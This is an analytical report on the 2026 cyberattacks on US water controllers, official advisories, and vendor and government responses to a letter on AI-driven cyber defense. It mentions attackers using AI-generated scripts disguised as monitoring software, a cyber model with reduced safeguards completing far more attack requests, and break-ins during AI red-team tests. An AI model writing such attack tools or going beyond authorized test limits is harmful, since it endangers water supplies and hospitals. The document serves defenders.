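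Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several lift stations. The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reports that crews ran the system by hand until they restored the connections on Tuesday afternoon, with no effect on water levels or quality. Maple Plain declared a local emergency but kept its water running. No Minnesota city issued a boil-water advisory or reported changed chemical levels, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems*.

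Cyberattacks also affected other states. Two New Jersey water utilities lost their automated systems and switched to manual operation without interrupting service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran* (2026). Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which kept operating safely, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

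In Clayton County, Georgia, a pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, leaving some customers with little or no water until about 4 a.m. The water authority advised people to boil their water until tests the next day showed it was safe. It later said that unauthorized cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure, so a cyber cause is probable but not confirmed.

The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert of 30 July, explains that a pump failure can lead to a boil-water notice because untreated ground water can seep into the pipes when pressure drops. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by then, with effects including flooding and lost pressure. CISA (2026) reported the same day that the attacks had caused boil-water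 notices and "sustained manual operations", and that the attackers had locked operators out of their own controllers.

Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* reported that CISA gave the first official count in August, "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water and wastewater sector during July. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* interpreted this as more than 100 utilities, but the number may be lower because one utility can have several exposed controllers. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and CISA's count included fewer than one in a thousand of them. Even so, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

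The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported on 2 August that US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks but had reached no definitive conclusion. The United States and Iran were at war, and on 22 July US agencies had updated a warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers targeting PLCs. As of 12 August, the US government had not officially blamed anyone, and neither Iran nor the best-known hacking groups linked to it had claimed responsibility.

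### The August advisory and the role of AI

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes a threat to Siemens industrial controllers from attackers using AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The most targeted sectors include water, energy, chemicals, food and manufacturing. The agencies believe that AI is "dramatically reducing" the skill and time needed to write such scripts.

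The agencies give no figure for that reduction. They also don't identify the attackers or the AI model, explain how they know that a model wrote the scripts, or compare these attackers with others working without AI. They may have evidence they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot judge from the advisory how much difference AI made.

The agencies also don't report that the scripts disrupted any plant. They assess the activity as "likely" reconnaissance, in which attackers study their targets and refine their methods to prepare for later disruption. That should not reassure operators much. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, head of the industrial security firm Frenos, as saying that the second half of such an operation "is cheap once the first half is done".

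The agencies mention known vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and poor passwords, but no new flaw in Siemens's controllers. Siemens did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

The FBI had seen the July attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, and the August advisory concerns a different manufacturer's. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) described "a wave of seemingly AI-assisted cyberattacks on U.S. water systems", but neither of the alerts of 30 July mentions AI. Officials have not established that AI was used in the attacks known to have disrupted water supplies, and no disruption from the AI-generated scripts has been confirmed. The attacks and the scripts both show that attackers are interested in badly protected controllers.

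### What a plant should do, in order

Most of the official advice predates the letter. CISA (2024) told water systems to reduce their exposure to the internet, change default passwords and make backups. The table lists the main steps in a sensible order for a plant that cannot shut down soon.

| Step | What the operator does | How to check it | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take controllers off the internet | Removes direct connections and sends any remote access through a secure gateway | Scan from outside, then inspect every site | Comparing network records to find forgotten devices |
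| 2. Change weak credentials | Sets a strong, unique password on each controller, modem and remote account | Confirm that no factory or shared password still works | Hardly at all |
| 3. Separate networks | Keeps plant equipment apart from office computers and lets only approved machines reach it | Confirm that an office computer cannot reach a controller | Reviewing firewall rules for mistakes |
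| 4. Keep offline backups | Stores a clean copy of each controller's program out of an intruder's reach | Restore the copy to a spare controller | Spotting changes, though manufacturers' own tools do this too |
| 5. Rehearse manual operation | Runs pumps and valves by hand | Hold a timed drill, including with the night shift | Drafting instructions, which staff must then test |
| 6. Patch in planned stops | Tests the update on spare equipment, then installs it during maintenance | Check the version and test the equipment before restarting | Finding flaws, and writing and testing patches |

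None of these steps requires AI. AI helps most with the last one, but even there a utility usually has to wait for the manufacturer. A small utility would probably gain more from spending its first month on the first two steps than from spending it learning to use a frontier model.

CISA's July alert put disconnection first, whereas the Siemens advisory lists patches ahead of it. Disconnecting first makes more sense for a plant with no planned shutdown, because it also blocks attacks over the internet that use flaws nobody has discovered yet. It is less convenient, since someone may have to drive to each tower or log in through a slower gateway. That matters to a utility with two operators, but Zonouz thinks disconnecting is worth the inconvenience.

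Finding the connections can be harder than removing them. Contractors sometimes install cellular modems that the utility never records and routine scans miss, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a plant is offline. For this reason, CISA told even well-run utilities to check for such modems. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups supplied by third parties, which may let an attacker use the same method against many of a supplier's customers. A utility should ask its contractor what it installed and whether the contractor can still log in.

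Some controllers also have a key switch that blocks changes to their program. The FBI and EPA recommend leaving it in the "run" position except during authorized work. An intruder can't turn a physical switch remotely. Staff have to check the program before locking it, because the switch would also lock in any harmful change an intruder had already made. Backups need the same check before anyone restores them.

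The FBI and EPA found that the harm the July attacks did at each utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual control. A utility can lose this skill as it automates, particularly when the people who remember the old procedures retire.

These steps would have stopped many of the July attacks, which targeted exposed devices with little protection. They are less certain to stop a patient intruder who enters through the office network or a supplier. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that hides inside critical infrastructure for long periods. AI may eventually be more useful against that kind of attacker. A Vanderbilt University project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to train AI agents to defend water systems in real time.

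### Are repairs too slow for the defenders' window?

John Gallagher, a vice president at the industrial security company Viakoo, objected most directly to the letter's optimism about essential services (*Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense*, Alger, 2026). He agreed that people can no longer fix weaknesses by hand fast enough to keep up with AI. But he argued that the signatories are wrong to think that being able to find and fix old flaws gives defenders an advantage, because in operational technology "the current pace of remediation is glacial".

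Operators have to schedule downtime carefully and coordinate changes across many devices and programs. A device may also fail to restart after the repair, which can cost far more than the repair itself. Gallagher doubted that industrial security teams could improve enough within a few months without more specific plans and money.

A simple calculation supports him. If a plant stops once a year for maintenance and patches come out at random times, the average patch waits six months to be installed. If attackers find each flaw four to seven months after defenders do, in line with the lag of open-weight models, between 42% and 67% of the patches would still be waiting when attackers find the flaws they fix. This leaves out the time the manufacturer needs to write and certify the patches.

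After the July attacks, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use, Daybreak access and technical help. It reports that teams used this support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running, so at least some repairs are possible without a shutdown.

OpenAI's account doesn't include enough detail to judge Gallagher's objection. It doesn't name the utilities, count the fixes or specify which machines they were for. The type of machine matters because correcting a firewall rule or patching a utility's reporting software is much easier in a running plant than updating the controller that runs its main pump. OpenAI also doesn't make clear whether the $1 million was a total or a limit for each recipient. SamSearch reported that Michigan's technology department had confirmed receiving the offer, but this doesn't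 show how much of it the state used. OpenAI has since included water utilities in its $1 billion program for defenders of essential services.

Compensating controls are a stronger answer because they do not depend on OpenAI's account. In the example above, the plant could take the controller off the internet this week and install the patch at the annual stop. The flaw would remain for months, but an outsider could no longer reach it directly. Someone already inside the plant's network still could, so the plant would still need the patch.

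The July attacks also suggest that slow patching was not the main problem. The alerts describe exposed controllers and poor passwords, which no patch would have corrected. This only partly supports the signatories' optimism, because operators can be slow to take simple measures too. Zonouz's team found more than 7,000 PLCs exposed to the internet and warned their owners, but only 30% took the devices offline. A better tool for finding flaws will not much help owners who leave a controller exposed after a personal warning.

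Gallagher proposes automated repair across all kinds of connected devices, an area of security his company works in. Automation could change the passwords on hundreds of devices in an afternoon, but it could not remove some causes of delay in OT, such as waiting for a manufacturer to certify a patch or for the next planned maintenance stop.

### Hospitals

There is less public evidence about AI and hospitals than about AI and water systems. The signatories name hospitals first among the services at risk, but the July attacks were on water systems, and the Siemens advisory does not list hospitals among the six most targeted sectors.

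Zonouz's team found exposed PLCs in hospitals as well as in water plants and airports. The American Hospital Association also passed on the warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers. The 22 July update from the FBI, CISA and NSA, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), added Siemens and Schneider Electric to the manufacturers whose controllers the hackers had targeted. Hospital engineers should therefore check the controllers that run their buildings, which the people who look after patient records may never have seen.

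Hospitals also depend on a small number of medical suppliers, so one successful attack on a supplier can affect many hospitals at once, including some whose own computers are well protected. In March 2026, hackers with ties to Iran broke into the US medical technology company Stryker and destroyed data. In late August, TechRadar reported that a cyberattack was causing a "global disruption" at Boston Scientific, another large device maker. The reports of these attacks do not attribute them to AI.

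The six steps need some changes for a hospital. A water utility can often disconnect a controller and send someone to check the pump, but many medical devices must exchange data with patient records all day. Hospitals therefore must rely more on separating networks, so that a scanner can reach the records system and little else. Rehearsing manual operation means practicing with paper charts and handwritten orders. Planned stops are harder to arrange in intensive care, where staff need a spare device before they can take one away for patching.

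Help from AI companies may reach hospitals later than water utilities. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC begins with defenders in the public sector and the water sector. OpenAI says only that the approach it develops "could eventually benefit" the wider membership, which includes public hospitals.

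## What security vendors are asked to do

The letter asks security vendors for continuous testing, affordable AI-based defense, and shared threat intelligence and playbooks. A small utility or hospital is more likely to get frontier AI through a security product than to apply for access to a model itself. Many signatories are security vendors themselves, so they could start without waiting for anyone else.

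### Testing defenses against frontier models

In a continuous test, a vendor uses a model to attack a customer's systems with permission and records which steps the defenses detect or block. The vendor and customer close the gaps, and the vendor runs the model again. Companies have long paid people to do this once or twice a year, but the results go out of date when the network changes or a better model appears. A vendor can use a model to repeat the attack after every change.

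These tests can find problems that a scanner would miss. Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* reports that 36% of the exposures the company's team found matched no entry in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws. Many involved several gaps that an attacker could combine. For example, an old password and a badly protected shared folder may each look minor but together lead to the payroll server. The figure comes from early work by a company that sells the tests.

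Test results can depend heavily on which model a vendor uses. CyberScoop reported an OpenAI comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has reduced safeguards, completed 95%. Refusals presumably explain most of that gap. A vendor that tested with the public model could mistake the model's refusals for a strong defense. The technology site The Stack pointed out that approved vendors can now sell tests with a model their customers probably can't get themselves, so a customer who doubts a result can't easily repeat the test.

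The tests also carry risks, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests for Anthropic and Meta showed. Dana Simberkoff, chief risk officer at the software company AvePoint, told Alger that she would want an independent review before each test, technical limits on where the model can go, a separate team watching it, and liability rules that keep outside victims from bearing the cost. These safeguards make testing more expensive. A vendor testing a water plant's defenses would also need spare controllers, because a successful attack on a live one could stop the pumps.

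### Tools that small operators can run

A free tool is of little use unless someone has time to install it, give it access to the right systems, read its findings and act on them. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a Microsoft-sponsored pilot that offered water utilities a free course in basic security with free coaching. The organizers hoped for up to 200 utilities over two years. Of the 113 that expressed interest, 72 began the course and 43 finished.

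The institute credits coaching with much of the success, reporting that 76.7% of coached utilities finished, compared with 23.3% of those that worked alone. These rates cannot be right, because 76.7% of the 60 coached utilities is 46, and only 43 utilities finished in total. The percentages do match shares of the 43 finishers, 33 with a coach and 10 without. If the institute reported those shares by mistake, 55% of the coached utilities finished and 83% of the others did. The 12 that declined a coach may have had more experienced staff, so coaching could still help, but this pilot is not good evidence for it.

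When the institute's survey asked what might stop utilities from acting on the training, 26 respondents cited a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance. At some utilities, the person taking the course was the only employee. The institute called more than 1,000 utilities, but only a handful started the course as a result. Over half of the utilities recruited through water associations finished it, compared with a third of the rest. This suggests that vendors should work through those associations instead of calling utilities directly.

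A managed service, where the vendor's staff run the tools and send the customer the results, suits such a utility better than software it must operate itself. The service still needs someone at the plant who can approve a change or inspect the pump. It also costs more to provide because the vendor pays for analysts as well as the model.

### Sharing warnings and playbooks

Much threat intelligence consists of indicators, which are traces of an attack such as a malicious file's fingerprint or an internet address the attackers used. A vendor finds them while investigating one victim and passes them on, directly to its customers or through a body such as MS-ISAC. Other organizations' security software can then block anything that matches.

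Delays add up. If a vendor takes two days to confirm an indicator, a sharing body takes another day to circulate it, and a utility's contractor loads updates once a week, the utility may wait ten days. Attackers, however, often use a newly published exploit within two days. File fingerprints also do little against an attacker who changes the file for each victim.

Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, told Alger that collective defense can't depend on "human-speed reports and static indicators". She wants automated warnings that let one defender's discovery protect others almost immediately. But mistakes would spread just as quickly. If a vendor wrongly flagged a server that delivers software updates, thousands of organizations could block it within minutes. Each automated warning should therefore carry a confidence rating and an expiry date, and the sender needs a fast way to withdraw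 it.

Information about how attackers behave stays useful for longer. *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026) gives the example of PowerView, a tool that maps privileged users and their connections in a Windows network. Frank, a co-founder of the security company SpecterOps, says publishing it let defenders reproduce attackers' techniques and learn to detect them. Publishing such a tool also helps attackers, so vendors have to weigh the benefit to each side every time.

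Vendors can sometimes share protection against a flaw without sharing its details. Palo Alto Networks (2026) offers "virtual patches", rules in a network security device that block attempts to exploit a flaw. The flawed machine keeps running, and attackers learn less about the flaw than they would from a published software patch. This compensating control works only on traffic that passes through the device. It would not protect a water tower's controller that an attacker could reach through a forgotten cellular modem.

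A playbook also needs testing. An instruction to isolate an infected server may be harmful if that server also runs the pumps, and nobody can follow it if the only person with the password is on leave. A vendor could try the playbook with one utility, then ask another with different equipment to follow it without help.

### Turning the three measures into numbers

The definitions below would express each of the signatories' three measures of progress as a percentage. The one-hour and 90-day limits are arbitrary, but a vendor should set such limits before it sees the results and then keep them.

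| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations protected | Organizations with all critical systems covered and someone answering alerts, which stopped a realistic test attack in the past 90 days | All organizations the vendor set out to protect, including those that dropped out |
| Time to contain an attack | Attacks cut off within an hour of the attacker's first entry | All test attacks and confirmed real intrusions, including those that nobody noticed at the time |
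| Fixes that hold | Fixes after which the original attack and close variants still fail on the live system 90 days later | All fixes that the vendor reported as finished at least 90 days ago |

Including test attacks in the second measure helps because testers know when each attack began and can count undetected attacks as failures.

The third measure is demanding for AI-written patches. *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) describes 6,080 patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software. Of these, 53.9% failed to fix the flaw, introduced a new one, or both. Only 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, and the remaining fifth fixed it but changed how the program worked. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* adds that at least a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile.

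These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which look far better. OpenAI reversed only 0.53% of the AI-written fixes in its sprint, but it counted fixes that had already passed tests on running copies of its services. 1Password counted every patch the models produced, except for 400 that it had flagged and excluded. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* acknowledges criticism that its conditions, which included cost limits and sometimes wrong information about the flaw, may have held the tools back. Its sample of six flaws is also small. Still, the study gives customers good reason to ask how a vendor tested its patches.

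### How a vendor can look better without improving

In this invented example, a vendor sets out to protect 1,000 small water utilities. It gives away 400 licenses in the first year and reaches a total of 800 by the end of the second, so it reports that it has doubled the number of protected utilities. Many of the new users never install the software, and others have nobody to answer its alerts. In both years, 240 utilities stop a test attack, so the share protected, as the table defines it, stays at 24%.

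If a vendor's containment rate counts only the attacks its software detects, the rate can rise while the vendor contains fewer attacks. For example, testers might launch 100 attacks a year. In the first year, the software detects 50 and the vendor contains 30 of them within an hour, so it reports a rate of 60%. Customers complain about false alarms, and the vendor makes the software less sensitive. The next year, the software detects only the 30 most obvious attacks, and the vendor contains 27 within an hour. The reported rate rises to 90%, but the share of all attacks contained within an hour falls from 30% to 27%.

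The vendor reports 1,000 fixes in the first year and 2,000 in the second. The extra 1,000 are patches that its AI tool has written but that the utilities have not installed, because they are waiting for a maintenance stop. In each year, 600 fixes are in place and working after 90 days, so the share of reported fixes that last falls from 60% to 30%.

The vendor's report can mislead customers even if everything in it is true. Customers could avoid this by asking for the denominator and the results of independent tests.

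Frank proposes a simpler question for boards: how many dangerous paths to the most important assets has the organization eliminated? This is a better measure than the number of alerts or licenses because it concerns what an attacker could reach. But the number eliminated goes up even if new paths appear faster than staff can close them. A company that removes 400 paths while its new AI agents and permissions create 500 is worse off, so the board would learn more from the number of paths that remain.

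*Issues found*, a list by the security firm Trail of Bits, is a partial model for public reporting on fixes. It gives the affected project, severity and status of each flaw, so outsiders can follow individual cases. Many entries are marked "PR" (pull request), meaning someone has proposed a change to the code. The list would be more useful if it also recorded when users received the fix and whether anyone had repeated the attack.

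Vendors have been less specific in their statements about the letter. Sophos agrees that progress should depend on whether organizations fix weaknesses and stop attacks, but the only figure it gives for the scale of its protection is "more than 625,000 customers".

### What vendors have done since the letter

On 3 September OpenAI announced that its partners in the Daybreak Defense Network were offering more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models. Some partners build the models into their software, and others use them in services run by their own staff. The network seems to be an older program renamed. In August, before the letter, CyberScoop reported a partnership program with 16 major security providers, and OpenAI was already recruiting for a "Daybreak Cyber partner program" with much the same wording it now uses for the network.

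OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, in a version saved on 2 December, gives 16 examples. CrowdStrike, for instance, uses the models to assess cloud risks, and Sophos uses them to check whether an attacker could really exploit a weakness. Cisco was still "validating" the models in its scanners. Several other examples concern the safety of customers' own AI agents. None mentions industrial controllers, water systems or hospitals, and the page gives no prices or customer numbers.

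The table separates what individual companies announced from any free help they mentioned.

| Company | Step | Free help |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | On 2 September, added GPT-5.6 Cyber to a risk-assessment service and announced controls for OpenAI's Codex agents | None announced |
| Palo Alto Networks | On 19 August, before the letter, launched its virtual-patching program for critical infrastructure | None announced; the patches are for joint customers with its partners |
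| Sophos | Signed the letter and pointed to its products and its work with OpenAI and Anthropic | A malware research dataset from 2020 |
| 1Password | On 28 August, linked the letter to its products for controlling what AI agents can access | Data from its patch study, which came out before the letter |
| SpecterOps | On 27 August, promised to strengthen its own defenses, help others and share tools and lessons | A free edition of its BloodHound software and old course materials, both available before the letter |

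CrowdStrike's announcement (2026) did not mention the letter, and the deal it announced probably would have happened without the letter, since such deals take time to negotiate. Palo Alto Networks has the program closest to what the signatories want for essential services. It works with equipment makers, including Siemens and Mitsubishi, and with Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organizations. Siemens was not among the early signatories, but its cooperation matters more than signing the letter would.

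1Password (2026) argues that each AI agent needs its own identity, limits and a record of its actions, which supports the letter's call for traceable agents. In 1Password's own June survey, 53% of technical employees said they gave AI agents too much access. Excessive access is a real problem, but the statement mainly offers customers tools that 1Password already sells.

Companies have continued to join the network. The consultancy TrustedSec joined on 8 October, though it described its use of the models as still only planned.

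None of the five companies in the table announced new free help for utilities or hospitals in these statements. John Strand, who owns a security company, asked in CPO Magazine why firms that earn billions from security do not offer free threat feeds, or free services to towns that can't afford them, though he acknowledged that some already do. Microsoft's *Enhancing cybersecurity for rural health resilience* describes an earlier program that offers free security assessments and training, and had enrolled more than 550 rural US hospitals, nearly a third of the total. Biometric Update reported that in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Ping Identity offered free security services to hospitals and to energy and water companies for at least a few months. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, which both signed the August letter, therefore have experience setting up such an offer.

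## What governments are asked to do

The signatories ask governments to coordinate and fund defense, speed up the expansion of trusted access, support essential services directly and "impose costs on attackers". Free help from vendors reaches only the hospitals and utilities that a company chooses to help. A government can pay for help for the others, make security compulsory and prosecute attackers.

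The United States is the most useful case to examine, because most of the signatories are American and the July water attacks happened there. When the letter came out, the country already had a program or law related to each request, but several of these were shrinking or close to expiring.

### Coordinating defense and sharing warnings

CISA coordinates civilian cyber defense in the United States. It has lost almost 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people, fewer than a third of the number who left. A week before the letter, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to examine how the losses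 had affected CISA's work.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks. He told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds context to only some publicly listed vulnerabilities (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He blamed smaller budgets and staffs for both changes. The second change could do more harm as AI finds more flaws, because organizations use that context to decide which ones to fix first.

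CISA has still done substantial work in 2026, including the July and August alerts on industrial controllers and its June directive on patching. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, Trump had told the agency to issue such directives. The directives bind only civilian federal agencies, so CISA can advise, but not order, a water utility to patch.

Companies share much of what they know about attacks under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they pass warnings to the government or to each other. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) records lapses of six weeks in late 2025 and three days in early 2026. Companies could still share information during the lapses, but the law did not protect anything new they shared.

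Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the House approved a stopgap budget five days after the letter, extending the law from 30 September to 11 December. The same extension appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated 2 August, so it was not a response to the letter. In early December, the law was due to expire in about a week.

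A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it for more than a year. He wants an amendment to stop federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. In November, 35 industry groups representing banks, utilities and others tried to bypass his opposition by asking Congress to extend the law through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

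It is unclear how much the uncertainty has reduced sharing. The industry groups argue that companies need legal certainty to share quickly, but Daniel had not seen "too much change" among those already sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. That seems plausible, since a utility that has never shared anything has less to lose by staying silent than a large security company, which also has lawyers and years of practice. A GAO report of 20 November also found that worries about liability make companies reluctant to share information about AI tools, which the 2015 law does not specifically address.

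The signatories also want governments to coordinate their response to attacks "around the world". The Five Eyes allies agreed on advice in their June statement, but it did not create a joint team to help victims recover.

### Money for states and local governments

For more than two decades, federal money supported MS-ISAC, which warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. The government withdrew part of this funding in March 2025, and MS-ISAC's operator, the Center for Internet Security, spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. The remaining funding ended that September. CISA (2025) described this as the "planned end" of the agreement and pointed local governments to grants, free tools and its own experts.

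MS-ISAC then began charging its members. Eleven states had agreed by February 2026 to pay for statewide membership, as the Center for Internet Security reported in *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026). Elsewhere, a small town may have to pay the fee itself or go without membership.

The grants CISA recommended were of limited help with that fee because the Department of Homeland Security had barred local governments from spending them on MS-ISAC services. On 16 June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles the payments, relaxed its position. StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can't be used on 'bundled' services* explains that a county could now buy a single service, such as network monitoring, but could not pay a membership fee that covered several. FEMA's reason was that it could not match the fee to the cost of each service.

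The Center for Internet Security tells local governments in an undated announcement, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that grants can pay for membership too. FEMA may have loosened the rule again, or the center may read it more generously. A county would be wise to get FEMA's answer in writing before it signs up.

The money is also running out. Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 with $1 billion, and the department opened the fourth and final round in August 2025. Congress revived the program's legal authority that November but, according to StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants* (2025), added no money for new grants. CyberScoop reported that a spending package in early 2026 moved the program's expiry date to 30 September. The Senate committee's August list of laws to extend beyond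 that date includes the threat-sharing law but not the grant program.

The House voted in November 2025 to renew the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program through 2033 (National Association of Counties, *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*). A year later, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew it (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026). Restoring the grants was also the top request for the coming year from NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, 2026).

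SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reports that state and local associations have asked for $300 million a year, and that states must pass on at least 80% of any grant to local governments. At that minimum, local governments would receive $240 million. Split among the country's more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, that is less than $1,600 each, which might replace an insecure modem but would not be enough to hire anyone. States would have to choose the systems with the worst weaknesses or buy services that many utilities can share.

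Senator Mark Warner's bill of June 2026 would give MS-ISAC, one such service, $50 million a year, a sixth of the sum requested for grants. A warning costs little more to send to 10,000 members than to 1,000, so the money would help more places than the same sum spent on grants, although MS-ISAC cannot replace a town's old equipment. *Congress Can Strengthen State and Local Cybersecurity in One Bill* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues for dealing with MS-ISAC and the grants together.

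OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its models, nominally as much as the whole federal program. But OpenAI sets the prices that determine the subsidy's stated value, and recipients cannot use a discount on its models to buy a firewall or pay a technician.

### Who decides which defenders get the best models

Developers run the best-known trusted-access programs, so governments need their cooperation to widen access. But in June 2026 the US government mostly used its influence to delay or restrict access.

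Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which became available again on 1 July. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

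In *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, written while the withdrawal was in force, security leaders Stamos, Abdine, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. They accepted that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but denied that they were uniquely good. As they understood it, the research behind the order tested whether a model could tell that a given piece of code was insecure. They argued that any model needs this skill to write secure code, and that GPT-5.5 and even a Chinese model could do the same.

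Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute partly support the security leaders, because GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview, though less often. However, the security leaders described a different kind of test, and officials may also have had evidence they did not publish. Many of the signatories run or work for security companies that use these models every day, so they have both relevant experience and a commercial interest.

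The withdrawal lasted 19 days. If defenders have a head start of four to seven months over people using open models, those relying on Fable or Mythos lost between 9% and 16% of it, unless they could switch to another model. The unpredictability may have done more damage than the lost days, because a hospital's security supplier will hesitate to build its service on a model that the government can remove without warning.

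Stamos and colleagues did not all support regulation, but they agreed that any rules should rest on scientific evaluations, go through a democratic rule-making process, give developers time to fix problems and restrict models as little as public safety allows. The Trump administration's AI testing framework fell short on openness. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not release its details.

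The United Kingdom is more open. Its AI Security Institute publishes its methods and scores, so anyone can challenge the government's evidence. Defenders can use these results and the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on the patch wave to learn what models can do and how to prepare, but the publications do not supply hospitals with models or technicians.

### Direct help for hospitals and utilities

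The signatories ask governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive AI, authorized testing and practical support "through trusted security providers and partners". In practice, governments would pay for or organize the work, and security companies would do much of it. That suits the many signatories who sell security, but it is also realistic, since few governments have enough specialists of their own.

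CISA's free tools and regional experts are the closest existing US equivalent. In June, Senator Warner asked the agency whether job cuts had weakened its regional support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). Regional staff are particularly useful to a utility with two operators, because someone has to visit pumping stations to find equipment such as a forgotten modem.

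The July attacks increased support for further government action. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes growing calls for minimum security standards for water utilities, more funding and better intelligence sharing. The standards and funding should come together, because poor utilities could not afford to comply on their own, and funding might otherwise be spent on equipment that leaves the controllers exposed.

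Federal guidance on AI risks is also slow. According to GAO, the government expected in February 2026 that it would take until 31 March 2027 to finish acting on a recommendation for better assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. That is seven months after the signatories warned of attacks "in the coming months".

By December, OpenAI's offers to states and utilities were among the most concrete examples of defensive AI reaching essential services. OpenAI is running its September training pilot with MS-ISAC, which the federal government built up and then stopped funding.

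### Making attackers pay

On 12 August, 15 days before the letter, Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to set up a program that uses private companies against foreign cybercriminals. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) stresses that participants would work under federal direction, control and oversight. Companies cannot hack criminals at will, despite what some headlines suggested, and a company that has been hacked still has no right to hack back on its own.

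Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security will run the program, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026). An accepted company could surveil a criminal group's systems, or disrupt or destroy them in "cyber effects" operations. *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, advised companies to wait for the eligibility standards, due in mid-October. Part of the policy is in a classified annex, so outsiders may never learn exactly what it permits.

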